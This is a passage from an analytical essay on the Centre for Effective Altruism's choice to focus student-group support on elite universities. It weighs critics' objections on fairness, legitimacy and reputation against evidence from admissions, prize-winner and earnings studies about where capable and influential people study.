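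The reply is that American students often choose a university for its general prestige, so the Ivy League still attracts many strong computer science students, even though Illinois would teach them better. The argument is more convincing for undergraduates than for doctoral students, who care more about the researchers they will work with. It is weaker in countries where students apply for a particular subject from the start.

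Choosing by department would require a way to estimate which students are likely to be interested in EA. Lemien proposed the share taking degrees in fields such as non-profit management or environmental studies. Another participant, Linch, thought this would be a poor guide and preferred signs such as medals in international science olympiads, an interest in analytic philosophy, or the number of EA members who had graduated from a university. Marcel noted that many of these describe individuals and that universities don't publish figures on them. He thought debating, ethics and Model United Nations clubs were worth investigating, since an outsider can find out how active they are. Counting existing EA alumni would favour universities where the movement had already recruited.

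### Which remedies organisations have tried

None of Lemien's eight universities joined the pilot, and neither did ETH Zurich, Toronto or Singapore. CEA said in 2024 that it might later extend the more intensive support to other universities. Organisations have mostly tried cheaper support for many campuses at once.

CEA's accelerator was the clearest example. Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023) reported in *Retrospective* that 63 new groups completed it in the autumn of 2022, and CEA estimated that the round took the work of about 0.9 full-time employees. Organisers said its three most valuable parts were the mentoring, the written guide and payment for their time. When CEA merged the accelerator into the Organizer Support Program in late 2023, it suspended guaranteed payments to organisers of new groups because it thought the money could do more good elsewhere.

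The remaining programme is inexpensive but does not accept every group that applies. In 2024 CEA accepted 63 of 90 applicant groups in spring and 66 of 85 in autumn. *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, CEA's page for autumn 2026 applicants, lists a one-hour introduction, three one-hour calls with a mentor and four optional workshops, and recommends further calls every week or two.

Online courses take even less of organisers' time. A student need only advertise EA Virtual Programs and meet the participants for lunch, because Virtual Programs places them in discussion groups and leads the sessions. The Georgia Tech founder estimated that this takes three hours of publicity and one to three hours a week, compared with 5 to 15 hours a week for a team running its own course. Groups at the University of Georgia and Hunter College in New York were starting this way in 2022. However, Virtual Programs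 cannot tell organisers which of their fellow students have applied.

Li and colleagues give CEA's counts for 2024 and 2025:

| | Introductory or online course graduates, 2024 | Same, 2025 | Highly engaged members, 2024 | Same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with broad support | about 650 | about 700 | about 200 | about 275 |
| Pilot groups | 113 | 235 | 36 | 84 |
| Online courses | 561 | 769 | – | – |

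In 2025 the broadly supported groups had more than three times as many highly engaged members as the pilot groups, and the online courses had more graduates than either. This supports the critics' claim that many suitable people study elsewhere. The pilot groups grew faster, adding 48 highly engaged members, while the far more numerous broadly supported groups added about 75. Based on Pijpers's 2024 estimate of staff time, these gains would be roughly proportional to the effort spent on each set of groups. But his estimate predates most of the growth, and the counts do not show how many members would have become involved anyway.

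Open Philanthropy came closest to paying good organisers wherever they were, through its University Organizer Fellowship, which people could apply for without having chosen a university. *University Organizer Fellowship*, a grants page last updated in May 2025, puts the total for 2022 to 2024 at about $6.8 million. An earlier edition lists Ateneo de Manila in the Philippines, Bern in Switzerland, Boğaziçi in Turkey and Chalmers in Sweden among the places supported, alongside Cambridge and Brown. The money therefore reached well beyond CEA's focus universities, though the list doesn't show how much each place received or what its group achieved. Kairos planned to apply a broadly similar standard when it took over the AI safety groups in 2025, so this approach partly survives for AI safety but hardly at all for general EA groups.

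Funding for professional city and national groups has also narrowed. CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*, a 2026 notice, confirms that existing groups will keep their funding, but CEA has ended most of its other help for them, and the programme remains closed to new applicants. New groups can still apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund. CEA had looked for a model it could copy from city to city, but found that the best groups worked in different ways and that their impact depended heavily on their leaders. This agrees with the Purdue organisers' view, and it makes supporting many groups cheaply with the same materials harder.

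Toronto shows how slowly a group can develop on a campus that several critics would have chosen. It had an in-person introductory course by 2022. Kostousov and Wan (2026) wrote in *Build a flourishing EA group at the University of Toronto* that the group still ran courses in autumn and winter but held no other community events, although the university has more than 100,000 students. They were looking for organisers to start regular socials, retreats and career talks that autumn, and a member of CEA's groups team offered support in reply.

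## The case against recruiting from an elite

If CEA added Toronto or Purdue to the list, it would still be choosing students partly by the standing of their university. Some critics object to this in itself, for at least five different reasons, and a reply that answers one often doesn't address another.

### Knowledge

A reader of the EA Forum essay on elitism thought it left out the biggest disadvantage, which is that the people deciding how to help the world least need help themselves and know least about what the world's problems feel like. They may therefore miss important problems, choose poor solutions or measure success by the wrong criteria.

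About ten anonymous members of the movement made a broader version of this argument in *Doing EA Better* (2023). Drawing on research into collective intelligence, or how well groups solve problems together, they said that successful groups have members with varied backgrounds and training, let people disagree with leaders, and use many sources of information. They described the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties or thirties from an upper-middle-class family who had studied philosophy, economics or a mathematical subject at an elite American or British university. They thought student recruitment deliberately targeted such people, "at least by proxy".

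If they are right, CEA's estimate of a Campus Specialist's value has another weakness, because CEA added up the value of ten graduates as if each contributed separately. If a group's judgement depends on its mix of people, a tenth Oxford philosopher may add less than a slightly weaker candidate who knows things the other nine don't. One forum commenter argued on this basis that a new group in Chile could be better for the movement than a new one at Harvard, even if its members were less qualified for existing EA jobs.

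The evidence that EA has suffered from its uniformity is weak. *Doing EA Better* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's observation that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking body, foresaw the danger to the fund itself. This was embarrassing for people who try to predict catastrophes, but one failure cannot show that a more varied group would have done better.

Another reader of the elitism essay replied that a group's habits matter more than its composition. People from only 10 or 20 universities can make good decisions if they test their ideas with the people they want to help, and a diverse group can still think alike if everyone reads the same material. Consultation partly answers the objection, because it is another way to get the missing knowledge. GiveDirectly, a charity with strong support in EA, goes further and gives poor people cash to spend as they choose.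 But consultation works best on questions that someone has already thought to ask, and people from other backgrounds might ask different ones.

The objection is strongest for work on global poverty. It is weaker for work on farm animals and future generations, because organisers cannot recruit either group. A longer list of American universities would barely help, because a student from Indiana is unlikely to know much more about malaria than one from Boston. Groups in poorer countries would help more. CEA could also recruit more historians, anthropologists and nurses at the universities it already supports.

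### Fairness

Admission to Harvard or Oxford depends partly on family money, schooling and country of birth. Extra support from CEA gives a further advantage to many people who were already advantaged.

Some students cannot afford a famous university even if they are good enough to get in. One forum reader pointed out that Oxford University advises undergraduates not to rely on paid work, although the city is one of Britain's most expensive. According to figures from *Cherwell*, an Oxford student newspaper, 20% of students there had a job, compared with 57% nationally. The reader calculated that even the maximum student loan left students £2,000 to £5,000 short each year, but acknowledged that many from poor families manage anyway.

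A common reply is that choosing an audience does not imply a judgement of anyone's worth. One EA member, who had not attended an elite university, argued that the focus is not a judgement about whether students deserve their places, only a guess about how much they could do for others from there. This is a good answer to the charge that CEA values Harvard students more as people, but it does not address the fairness objection, which is about who receives mentoring, retreats and introductions to employers. These benefits are useful whatever CEA thinks of the recipients.

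A member of CEA's groups team gave a better reply, similar to Pijpers's case for the pilot. She agreed that students at top universities enjoyed unfair advantages, but thought CEA should use those advantages to do good. She answered the objection directly by explaining who gains from the unequal treatment. A student in Manila who misses a retreat loses far less than a child who dies of malaria. But her argument holds only if the extra support achieves more at the chosen universities than it would elsewhere, which CEA has not shown.

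One critic objected that this reply amounts to surrendering to an unequal system instead of trying to change it. Another participant thought changing the system was the wrong job for EA. He argued that improving the prospects of American students at less famous universities is neither neglected nor cost-effective, so it is worthwhile only if it helps EA's other work. His argument is convincing for American students, but less so for students in poor countries, who have fewer alternatives.

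A third critic thought CEA was choosing between paying organisers at a few universities very well and starting more groups elsewhere. The critic found it misleading to compare a group at Oxford with one at Oxford Brookes, the less prestigious university in the same city, as people usually did. This criticism has weakened somewhat since December 2024, because most organisers at the pilot universities are now unpaid too.

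Any list of universities excludes someone, even a long one, so CEA would need other selection criteria to meet the objection. *We are incredibly homogenous*, an extract from *Doing EA Better*, recommends involving more universities and basing group funding less on prestige and more on the quality of the proposal. A forum reader suggested giving extra weight to people from the best departments in countries without a top-100 university, and thought a fairer system would also be more accurate. Neither method would be perfectly fair. Written proposals, for example, favour students with good English and experienced advisers.

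### Legitimacy

Some critics worry more about who holds power than about who receives help. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised the study of existential risks, threats that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. EA donors have funded much of this field. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so both were insiders at universities CEA favoured.

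They took their definition of an elite from the political theorist Hélène Landemore. An elite is a group that has the power to make decisions and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. By this definition, they found the field "decidedly elitist". Its most influential approach combines longtermism with two other uncommon views:

- total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of wellbeing
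- transhumanism, which values the exploration of ways of living beyond present human biology

Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp thought it risky and undemocratic for a powerful minority to study everyone's future on the basis of values that few people share, though they did not claim that unpopular views are false. When they republished the paper in 2024, they added to its opening summary that studying the future this way suits the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk.

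Crary (2024), a moral philosopher, argued that EA as a whole directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year and influences US politics with little accountability, as some other very large philanthropies do. Jacobs (2025), in *How democratic is effective altruism really*, criticised the influence of a few wealthy donors and the movement's lack of global representation.

Unlike the other objections, the one about legitimacy becomes stronger if CEA's strategy works. If the graduates it recruits become senior officials, major donors and leading AI researchers, a small group of similar people will have more power over others who never chose them. Some of this power would be subject to checks, since an effective altruist in parliament still has to win elections, but a large donor doesn't.

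Some effective altruists reply that the movement already works for the global poor, animals and future generations, who have very little political power. This may be true, but it is about who benefits rather than who decides. Another reply is that most people do not care whether charity is effective, so a fully democratic EA would have to stop doing EA. That is a reason not to put grants to a worldwide vote, but Cremer and Kemp had asked for deliberation, in which people examine the evidence and discuss it before deciding.

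A stronger reply is that how an organisation is governed is a separate question from how it chooses its grants. One forum reader thought that using democratic methods for funding would rule out projects with a small chance of great success and make it impossible to find neglected causes. Popular causes are rarely neglected, so the worry is reasonable, but it is not a reason to deny members a say in an organisation's broad strategy or in who sits on its board.

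There is also a philosophical case against requiring democracy. John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, and concluded that they would insist on equal political liberty. Porter and Gibbons (2024), in *Existential risk and equal political liberty*, replied that such people would care greatly about existential risk and, since nobody knows which political system reduces it most, would have reason to allow experiments with different systems, including some undemocratic ones. If Porter and Gibbons are right, the lack of democracy in EA is not unjust in itself. But their argument gives no reason to trust the people who currently hold power in the movement, and it also supports trying the critics' reforms.

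Those reforms are fairly specific. *Doing EA Better* endorses a plan by Cremer under which EA would make its funding decisions collectively within five years. The plan has several parts:

- EA funders would set aside small sums in a low-risk cause area and try several ways of deciding together.
- In parallel, random samples of EA members would review the decisions of an existing funding committee.
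- Subject experts would take part in every method.
- Each decision would begin with a public discussion and end with a vote.

The essay also recommends assemblies of randomly chosen people, which Ireland and Mongolia have used for major political decisions. Its authors complained that EA leaders had rejected even small experiments with little explanation.

Supporting 50 more universities would not meet this objection, because it would not give students or anyone else a say over grants. But recruitment would matter more if EA adopted the reforms. A random sample of members can only reflect whoever has joined, so a movement that recruited mainly at ten universities would give their graduates most of the votes. Cremer's plan would reduce this problem by letting people outside EA take part in some decisions.

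### Self-reinforcement

A movement that begins with graduates of a few universities may keep choosing more of them, because they know each other and value the same achievements. CEA's hiring offers some support for this. It thought recent graduates had an advantage as Campus Specialists at their own universities, so the people it had recruited at elite universities became strong candidates for the paid job of recruiting others. *If EA community building could be net negative what follows* warns of an EA "apparatchik class", people whose careers consist of running the movement. It suggests recruiting through projects that also do good directly, and adopting Cremer's reforms.

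*Doing EA Better* gives examples of close ties between funders and the organisations they fund. Six of Open Philanthropy's staff, about 10%, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Luke Muehlhauser moved to Open Philanthropy in 2015 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation he had led, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 less than two years later. The essay does not accuse Muehlhauser of wrongdoing. In 2019, conflict-of-interest statements showed that the Long-Term Future Fund, another EA grantmaker, had made several grants to its grantmakers' housemates and friends.

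These examples are evidence of a close social network, but they reveal little about universities, since friendships can exclude outsiders as effectively as degrees can. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, never finished high school and still became one of the most respected people in AI safety. In a discussion of his case, one forum reader said that dropping out is less risky for people with other advantages.

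A group can also become more uniform because its critics leave or stay quiet. *Doing EA Better* was published anonymously because its writers feared losing work and funding. It reported that senior figures had tried to stop the publication of *Democratising Risk*, largely because they thought it might offend funders, and that Cremer and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper. One reader of Cremer and Kemp's own account replied that the pain of writing a paper is no evidence that its arguments are right. That is true, but it does not answer the complaint about how the movement treats dissent.

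The best evidence against the objection comes from hiring. Someone who had helped to screen perhaps 10,000 applicants for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, saw no link between attending an elite university and doing well in its test tasks or jobs. A colleague was sceptical because at least 5 of the 12 people in its longtermism team had attended one. The first person then found that 13 of the 41 research and executive staff had studied or worked at a top-25 university, as had 5 of the 12 managers. Rethink Priorities does not record its applicants' universities, so nobody can tell from these counts whether elite candidates did better. But the counts do suggest that an EA employer can find most of its researchers and executives elsewhere if it tests what applicants can do.

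The organiser from Chile is another counterexample to the claim that the network admits only people from elite universities. As a student, they started a university group with funding from CEA's accelerator, careers advice from 80,000 Hours and mentoring from the Organizer Support Program, and CEA's groups team later hired them. The organiser, who admitted to being biased, thought CEA could recognise talent outside the top universities and said most of the team's work went into support open to any university. One case doesn't show how common such careers are, and this one depended on help that was available outside the selected universities.

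To meet the objection, EA organisations would need to change how they choose staff and grantmakers. The essay on elitism recommended ignoring prestige for entry-level jobs but considering it for senior ones. One reader argued the opposite, because senior applicants have past work to show while beginners often have little except their education. The reader also thought it wrong to attract talented people from ordinary universities into junior EA jobs unless they had a real chance of promotion. Recruiting from more universities would help only slowly, as their graduates gained enough experience to hire others.

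### Reputation

Finally, a movement that looks elitist may lose members and allies, even if it has good reasons for choosing particular universities. A former organiser from the Global South described this effect in an essay about leaving the EA community. She had defended EA against the charge of elitism and helped with CEA's support for other universities. When she read that CEA would prioritise the Ivy League and other top universities, her "heart actually dropped". She understood the reasoning but still felt less worthy of being in EA, as if CEA had favourite children. She said others had written to her privately about similar feelings. She also had other reasons for leaving, including painful personal experiences.

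She thought prestige could also attract the wrong people. Other organisers had advised her to make EA look prestigious, and this brought in some students who mainly wanted positions or funding. One seemed fully committed to her university group but then disappeared, leaving it in crisis. The student later admitted that the position and EA's image had excited them.

In the discussion of her essay, one participant pointed out that groups outside the top universities still received more outside help than most student societies. This is a good answer to the claim that EA excludes other students, and the Chilean organiser's career supports it. But it largely misses the former organiser's point. She knew that CEA still helped other groups; she was hurt to learn where it ranked hers.

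How much a bad reputation harms the movement also depends on what the movement needs. One forum reader cited Federal Reserve figures showing that the richest 10% of American households owned $100.6 trillion, compared with $44.3 trillion for everyone else. An organisation that wants donations quickly has a reason to court the rich, but doing so may alienate the other 90%, whose support it would need to grow into a mass movement. Another reader suggested that EA could present itself as more diverse than it is, while admitting that this would be dishonest. If critics found out, it would also confirm their suspicions.

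EA's critics can make it less welcoming too. Readers of *We are incredibly homogenous* discussed a response by Ozy Brennan, who warned that calling the movement uniform can imply that its members from underrepresented groups don't exist. Many members take the criticism seriously. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Griffes (2023) shared a press article Cremer wrote after the FTX collapse. One reader found some of Cremer's concerns very legitimate and hoped she would not give up on the community.

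CEA could reduce the damage by supporting more universities, but students just below the new cut-off would feel as overlooked as before. It might do better to choose groups openly on the quality of their organisers and plans, because students can improve a weak plan but cannot easily change university.

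## Where capable and influential people study

If CEA chose groups by the quality of their organisers, how much it lost would depend on how many of the students it wants are at universities outside its list. The share of strong students at each university and the total number of them can give opposite answers, because Harvard has a higher share than almost any state university but is much smaller.

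### Admissions and test scores

In 2022 Aaron Bergman, a recent Georgetown graduate, tried to work out how many of the strongest American applicants get into the most famous universities. Universities publish enrolled students' scores on the SAT, the main American admissions test, but reveal little about the applicants they reject, so public data don't show how likely an applicant with a given score is to get in. Bergman could estimate this for his own high school, a good public school in a fairly wealthy area, because he still had access to a website that showed anonymous grades, scores and admission results for its students.

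He looked at applicants from 2018 to 2021 who had scored at least 1560 out of 1600 on the SAT or 35 out of 36 on the ACT. These scores put them in about the top 0.5% of test takers and level with the upper quarter of students at the best-known universities. Yale accepted 24% of them, a higher rate than the other four universities he checked, which were Harvard, Princeton, MIT and Stanford. He concluded that an applicant with a top score has roughly a 20% chance of getting into any one top university.

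Most such students apply to several. If the five universities made their decisions independently, 57.6% of these applicants would get at least one offer, which corresponds to an average acceptance rate of about 16%. But the universities look for similar things, so some applicants get several offers while others get none. If all five wanted exactly the same people, the figure would fall to 24%. Bergman guessed that the actual figure was about 35%, which would leave about two-thirds of these very strong applicants without an offer from any of the five.

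One school is a small sample, and applicants from schools like Bergman's may be unusually unlikely to get in. *Diversifying Society's Leaders* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023), a large study of admissions to elite American colleges, found that among applicants with the same test score, those from affluent public high schools were the least likely to be admitted. Those from non-religious private schools were twice as likely. But most middle-class applicants come from schools like Bergman's, so his result doesn't just reflect one unusual school.

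National figures also support him. At about 50 colleges, at least a quarter of students had scored 1510 or more on the SAT, the median at Harvard and Princeton. At about 85 colleges, at least a quarter had scored 1460, which three-quarters of Harvard students reach. One was the University of Maryland, which ranked 59th nationally and accepted about half of its applicants. The best students at the top 50 or so colleges therefore have similar scores, and the top ten differ mainly in having few students with lower scores. A reader noticed that one of Bergman's charts gave Penn State almost the same scores as Harvard. Bergman had probably confused it with the University of Pennsylvania, but the general pattern doesn't depend on that entry.

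Talented students are spread across universities partly because of money. A reader who had scored about 1580 on the SAT went to Maryland because it offered a full scholarship and a higher-ranked university did not. He expected most of the very best students to be at the top universities, with a handful at each of the other colleges that use scholarships to attract them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that at 15 he had a perfect SAT score and a single-author paper at a major conference, but all five of Bergman's universities rejected him. He went to Cornell and later became a professor at MIT. He now teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, where almost every year he meets undergraduates he would have been thrilled to have at MIT.

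Some readers thought Bergman had answered the wrong question. A recruiter choosing between two campuses needs to know what share of the students at each are exceptional. Bergman's 20% is closer to the share of exceptional students who attend elite universities. That figure is more useful for deciding how much to spend on campus groups compared with online courses or conferences that can select able people from any university.

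### A higher bar

Bergman assumed that test scores are a fair measure of intelligence. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* (Wai, Brown and Chabris, 2018) also describes the SAT and ACT as reasonably good proxies for general cognitive ability. But both tests have a low ceiling, so they cannot distinguish very good students from extraordinary ones. According to one of Bergman's readers, about 5,500 students a year get a perfect ACT score and about 4,500 get at least 1570 on the SAT. Entrance exams in China and India seem to be better at distinguishing among top students.

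Another reader argued that Bergman's result reverses if the bar is higher. Of the roughly 40 people this reader knew who had attended training camps for academic olympiads or reached the final of a national research contest, all but one or two were at top-ten universities. The reader estimated that there are 5,000 to 10,000 such students across four year groups, by counting the best 500 in each of about ten subjects, with one or two ways to excel in each. If almost all of them were at ten universities with 7,000 undergraduates each, they would make up 7 to 14% of the students there, which is believable. The reader concluded that the vast majority of funding for university groups should go to the most selective universities.

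The 40 acquaintances are weak evidence, because people who attend elite universities mostly meet others who do. But there is a good reason to expect some reversal. Admissions officers can see an olympiad medal, which distinguishes an applicant from thousands of others with nearly perfect scores. Differences above the SAT's ceiling also seem to matter later in life. A forum participant cited a long-running American study of 2,329 people who had been in the top 1% for ability at age 13. Of those in the top quarter of this group, about 34% had a doctorate more than 25 years later, and about 12% had filed a patent.

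Bergman and his critic can both be right, because very good students attend dozens of American universities, while the few hundred best in a subject probably cluster at a handful. Which group CEA should look for depends on the work it wants them to do. One reader thought EA already had plenty of analytical people but was short of communicators and organisers, whom SAT scores and olympiad medals would not identify.

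### Prizewinners and founders

Another test is to look at where successful people studied. Linch counted the 22 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, since 2002. Buhl then helped him list the undergraduate universities of recent winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, and of founders of companies worth over $10 billion.

| | Top-ten US university | Other US university | Oxford or Cambridge | Other university outside the US |
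|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award winners, last 20 years (32) | 6 | 16 | 3 | 7 |
| Founders with known education (97) | 19 | 32 | 0 | 46 |
| Fields medallists since 2002 (22) | 1 | 0 | 21 outside the US, not counted separately | |

Headcounts support the critics of CEA's list. The top ten American universities, Oxford and Cambridge together account for 9 of the 32 Turing Award winners and 19 of the 97 founders, so a recruiter who visited only those twelve would have missed 72% of the winners and 80% of the founders.

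The same numbers support a focus on elite universities once enrollment is taken into account. Among people who studied in the US, the top ten universities educated 27% of the Turing Award winners and 37% of the founders. Twelve elite American colleges, roughly the same group, enroll less than 1% of the country's students, according to Chetty and colleagues. A student at one of them was perhaps 30 or 40 times as likely as an average American student to appear in the table. Buhl thought the results justified a considerable focus on top US universities for anyone who wanted to recruit extremely successful people.

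The Fields medallists are harder to interpret. Only one took a first degree in the US, at Harvard, which is very weak evidence for favouring elite American universities over other American ones. The other 21 are a stronger argument for looking abroad. Many of them studied at very selective places, including several French winners who attended the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, so they support a more international list of universities better than they support ignoring selectivity. Some also moved to elite American universities for their doctorates, as Terence Tao did in going from Flinders University in Adelaide to Princeton. Among the Turing Award winners, the share at top-ten American universities rises from 19% for first degrees to 28% for doctorates, so a group that admits graduate students would meet some of these people later.

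All three counts are based on past university choices. Most of the Turing Award winners chose a university several decades ago, when American universities recruited differently and fewer students from Asia could attend them. About half of the US founders under 35 had been at MIT or Stanford, which may mean that talent has become more concentrated. It may also mean that a Stanford degree itself helps people succeed, a possibility Bergman raised in reply to the counts.

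### The cost of a group and the cost of a student

Critics of CEA's list also pointed out that about a third of Nobel prizes went to people whose first degree was from outside the world's top 100 universities. A defender replied that graduates of the top 100 must then have won the other two-thirds, although the world has some 30,000 universities.

Suppose today's students include 270 future prizewinners. A third of them attend the ten most productive universities, a third attend the next 90, and the rest are spread over all the others. Each of the first ten universities then has nine future prizewinners, each of the next 90 has one, and only about one in 330 of the remaining universities has any.

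If a group costs the same on every campus and reaches everyone there, ten groups at the top universities would find 90 of these people, while ten in the next tier would find 10. CEA would need all 90 groups in the next tier to match the top ten. Supporting the next tier would make sense only once the top ten had enough help, or if each group in the next tier cost no more than a ninth as much as one at a top university.

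Now suppose the work grows with the number of students reached, for example because an organiser has to talk to everyone individually. If a top university has 8,000 students and one in the next tier has 32,000, an organiser must talk to about 900 students for each future prizewinner at the top university and 32,000 at the other. The top university's advantage grows from 9 times to 36 times.

With a lower bar, the better choice of university depends on whether CEA pays by the group or by the conversation. If CEA wanted students with SAT scores of at least 1460, three-quarters of Harvard's roughly 7,000 undergraduates would qualify, or 5,250 people. Maryland has around 30,000 undergraduates, of whom about a quarter would qualify, or 7,500. If CEA paid $10,000 for a group that reached the whole campus, it would spend about $1.90 per suitable student at Harvard and $1.33 at Maryland. If it paid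 $20 for each conversation, it would spend about $27 per suitable student at Harvard and $80 at Maryland. So Maryland is about 1.4 times as cost-effective when CEA pays by the group, and Harvard is three times as cost-effective when it pays by the conversation.

CEA's own spending has shifted towards costs per group. A Campus Specialist's salary paid for hours of conversation with students. CEA now pays for little besides mentoring calls and grants for books or snacks, and these costs depend mostly on the number of groups. This makes large universities more attractive than they were in 2021, although CEA still defines a top university by density.

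But a student group reaches only a small share of a campus. A group that met CEA's target for pilot groups, 50 students a year on the introductory course, would reach about 0.7% of Harvard's undergraduates or less than 0.2% of Maryland's. Who applies therefore matters most, and organisers can influence this with a careful application form or by focusing on the honours college. CEA could learn more from comparing applicants at a few universities of each kind than from comparing SAT scores.

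### The universities of the powerful

CEA defines top universities in terms of influence, which is more concentrated than academic ability. Chetty and colleagues studied the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight in the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). Fewer than 0.5% of Americans attend one, but their graduates make up more than 10% of the chief executives of the 500 largest US companies, a quarter of senators and three-quarters of the Supreme Court justices appointed in the past half-century. Of the eight American universities in CEA's pilot, all but Berkeley are Ivy-Plus colleges.

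The psychologist Jonathan Wai has found similar concentration in many other groups. He first studied billionaires, chief executives, federal judges and members of Congress. He told the Rotman School of Management in an interview that he later extended this work to more than 4,000 members of the global elite, including World Economic Forum attendees. In 2024 he and his colleagues studied 30 groups of high achievers, from US presidents to Nobel prize winners, and found that a very small number of universities had educated a large percentage of them.

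Wai also wanted to know whether powerful people are unusually intelligent. He rarely had their test scores, so he inferred their ability from the selectivity of their universities. *The Role of Elite Education* (Wai, Makel and Gambrell, 2019) uses this method for *Time* magazine's list of 100 influential people. The psychologist Robert Sternberg (2019) replied that elite universities also admit people for their musical talent, apparent leadership or charm, and reject many with excellent scores. Bergman's data support Sternberg on this. Wai's work is therefore good evidence of where powerful people studied, but weaker evidence of how able they are.

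Where powerful people studied also depends on who counts as powerful. Smarick (2025), in *The Surprising Role of Public Universities in Forging America's Leaders*, looked at governors, attorneys general, state supreme court justices, state education chiefs and the leaders of state legislatures. In every group, more people had attended a flagship public university than an Ivy-Plus college. Legislative leaders were seven times as likely to have attended a flagship as an Ivy-Plus college. The universities of Arkansas, Mississippi and Wyoming had each educated more of these officials than Stanford or Princeton. In 18 states, none of the officials had a first degree from an Ivy-Plus college, though in California and Connecticut nearly half did.

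Smarick also criticised how other researchers define success. Chetty and colleagues call an employer elite if it hires an unusually large number of Ivy-Plus graduates, so elite employers have many such graduates by definition. Among the 30 categories in Wai's 2024 study, the Harvard faculty, which chooses its own members, had the highest share of Harvard graduates, at almost 50%. Smarick found that most of the best-known consulting, finance and law firms are headquartered in Boston or New York, where an Ivy-Plus degree counts most.

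Smarick's results show that American leaders don't all come from the same dozen places, but this helps a recruiter less than it first seems to. The 49 governors with degrees had attended 46 different colleges, so a group at any one of them would have met about one future governor in a generation. Raw counts of leaders are also misleading, because the flagships have far more students. If the 50 flagships average 20,000 undergraduates, they have a million between them, about 11 times as many as the Ivy-Plus colleges. A student at an Ivy-Plus college may therefore be at least as likely as one at a flagship to lead a state legislature. Smarick's work is most relevant to an organisation that wants to influence a particular state, since that state's future officials are probably studying there now.

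### Selection and advantage

An elite university might produce influential graduates because it selects people who would have succeeded anywhere, or because it gives them advantages they would not have had elsewhere. To separate these explanations, Chetty and colleagues linked tax records and test scores to admissions files from several Ivy-Plus colleges and from public universities.

The study's main method is to compare applicants who were admitted from a waiting list with those who weren't. The Ivy-Plus colleges in the study put about 10% of applicants on a waiting list and later admitted about 3% of those on it, often to fill a particular gap, such as a missing region or an instrument in the orchestra. If these decisions have little to do with how promising an applicant is, any later difference between the two groups must come mainly from the college.

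The researchers checked this by looking at how other Ivy-Plus colleges treated the same applicants. Applicants whom one college admitted outright had about a 50% chance of getting into another, compared with less than 10% for those it rejected outright. Among people on the waiting list, those who got in did no better at other colleges than those who didn't. Children of alumni and of very rich parents were more likely to be admitted from the list, but the results hardly changed when the researchers excluded them and recruited athletes.

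They then estimated how the same students would have done at one of nine highly selective public universities, a group that includes Berkeley, Michigan and Texas at Austin:

| Outcome | At a selective public university | At an Ivy-Plus college |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reach the top 1% of earners at age 33 | 10.4% | 15.0% |
| Attends an elite graduate school at age 28 | 6.2% | 11.7% |
| Works at a prestigious firm | 8.0% | 24.5% |

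These figures come from the 2023 working paper, which predicted most of the earnings from people's employers at age 25. Its main estimate was that attending an Ivy-Plus college raises the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 60%. In the final version, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026) lowered this to 50%, but still found that attendance nearly doubles the chance of going to an elite graduate school and almost triples the chance of working at a prestigious firm. Smarick's objection applies fully to the finding about prestigious firms and partly to the one about graduate schools, but not to the one about earnings.

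A well-known earlier study, published in 2002 by the economists Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger, seemed to contradict this. It compared students who had offers from the same colleges but chose different ones, and found that attending a more selective college made little difference to average earnings. Admissions officers read essays and references that economists never see, so students with the same offers are probably similar in ways that test scores don't measure. However, students who are confident of succeeding anyway may choose the cheaper college, which would hide some of the benefit of attending a more selective one.

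When Chetty and colleagues repeated this comparison with more data, they also found very little effect on average earnings. But the students who chose an Ivy-Plus college were about four percentage points more likely to reach the top 1%, close to the result from the waiting lists. The two studies are compatible because an elite college has little effect on most of its students' incomes but makes a few of them much more likely to earn a very high income. The newer result is more relevant to CEA because the argument for concentrating on elite universities is about those few.

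Elite colleges both select students who are likely to succeed and improve their chances. Ivy-Plus students are more likely to reach the top 1% of earners than students at selective public universities, and Chetty and colleagues attributed about 60% of that gap to the colleges themselves and about 40% to their choice of students. Combined with the 60% increase in the working paper, this means that an Ivy-Plus student is about 2.7 times as likely to reach the top 1% as a student at one of the nine public universities. A public university with four times as many students as an Ivy-Plus college would still produce about one and a half times as many top earners. The gap is wider at the very highest incomes, where the smaller college could produce a larger number of top earners as well as a larger share.

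There are limits to what CEA can learn from these results. The study followed people only into their early thirties, so it could not measure who becomes a senator or a foundation president. It covered only American citizens and permanent residents, and no British universities. High pay is also only a rough measure of the influence CEA has in mind, although it matters for donations.

### Consequences for a recruiter

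The reason elite universities' graduates do so well matters when CEA compares two equally able students, though it would not if CEA only wanted to predict which students will become powerful. If elite universities only selected talent, a scholarship student at Maryland would be as good a prospect as a Yale student with the same record, and CEA could find both through test scores or competitions. Because the university also confers an advantage, the Yale student will probably have more influence on average, even with no more ability. This is a stronger reason to focus on elite campuses for CEA's goals in policy and philanthropy than for its goals in research.

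Much of the advantage comes through graduate schools and employers. A group that persuades members to skip these and join a small charity at 22 may give up part of what made the campus attractive. At other universities, such as Purdue or Maryland, groups could usefully encourage members to attend elite graduate schools, where they can still gain some of the same advantage.

The research is also informative about whom to look for within an elite university. Chetty and colleagues found that children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college as middle-class children with similar scores. At the flagship public universities they studied, rich applicants had no such advantage in admissions. The working paper put two-thirds of the attendance gap down to admissions decisions, which favoured three kinds of applicant:

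- children of alumni, who accounted for 46% of the rich applicants' advantage
- applicants with impressive activities and references, who accounted for 31%
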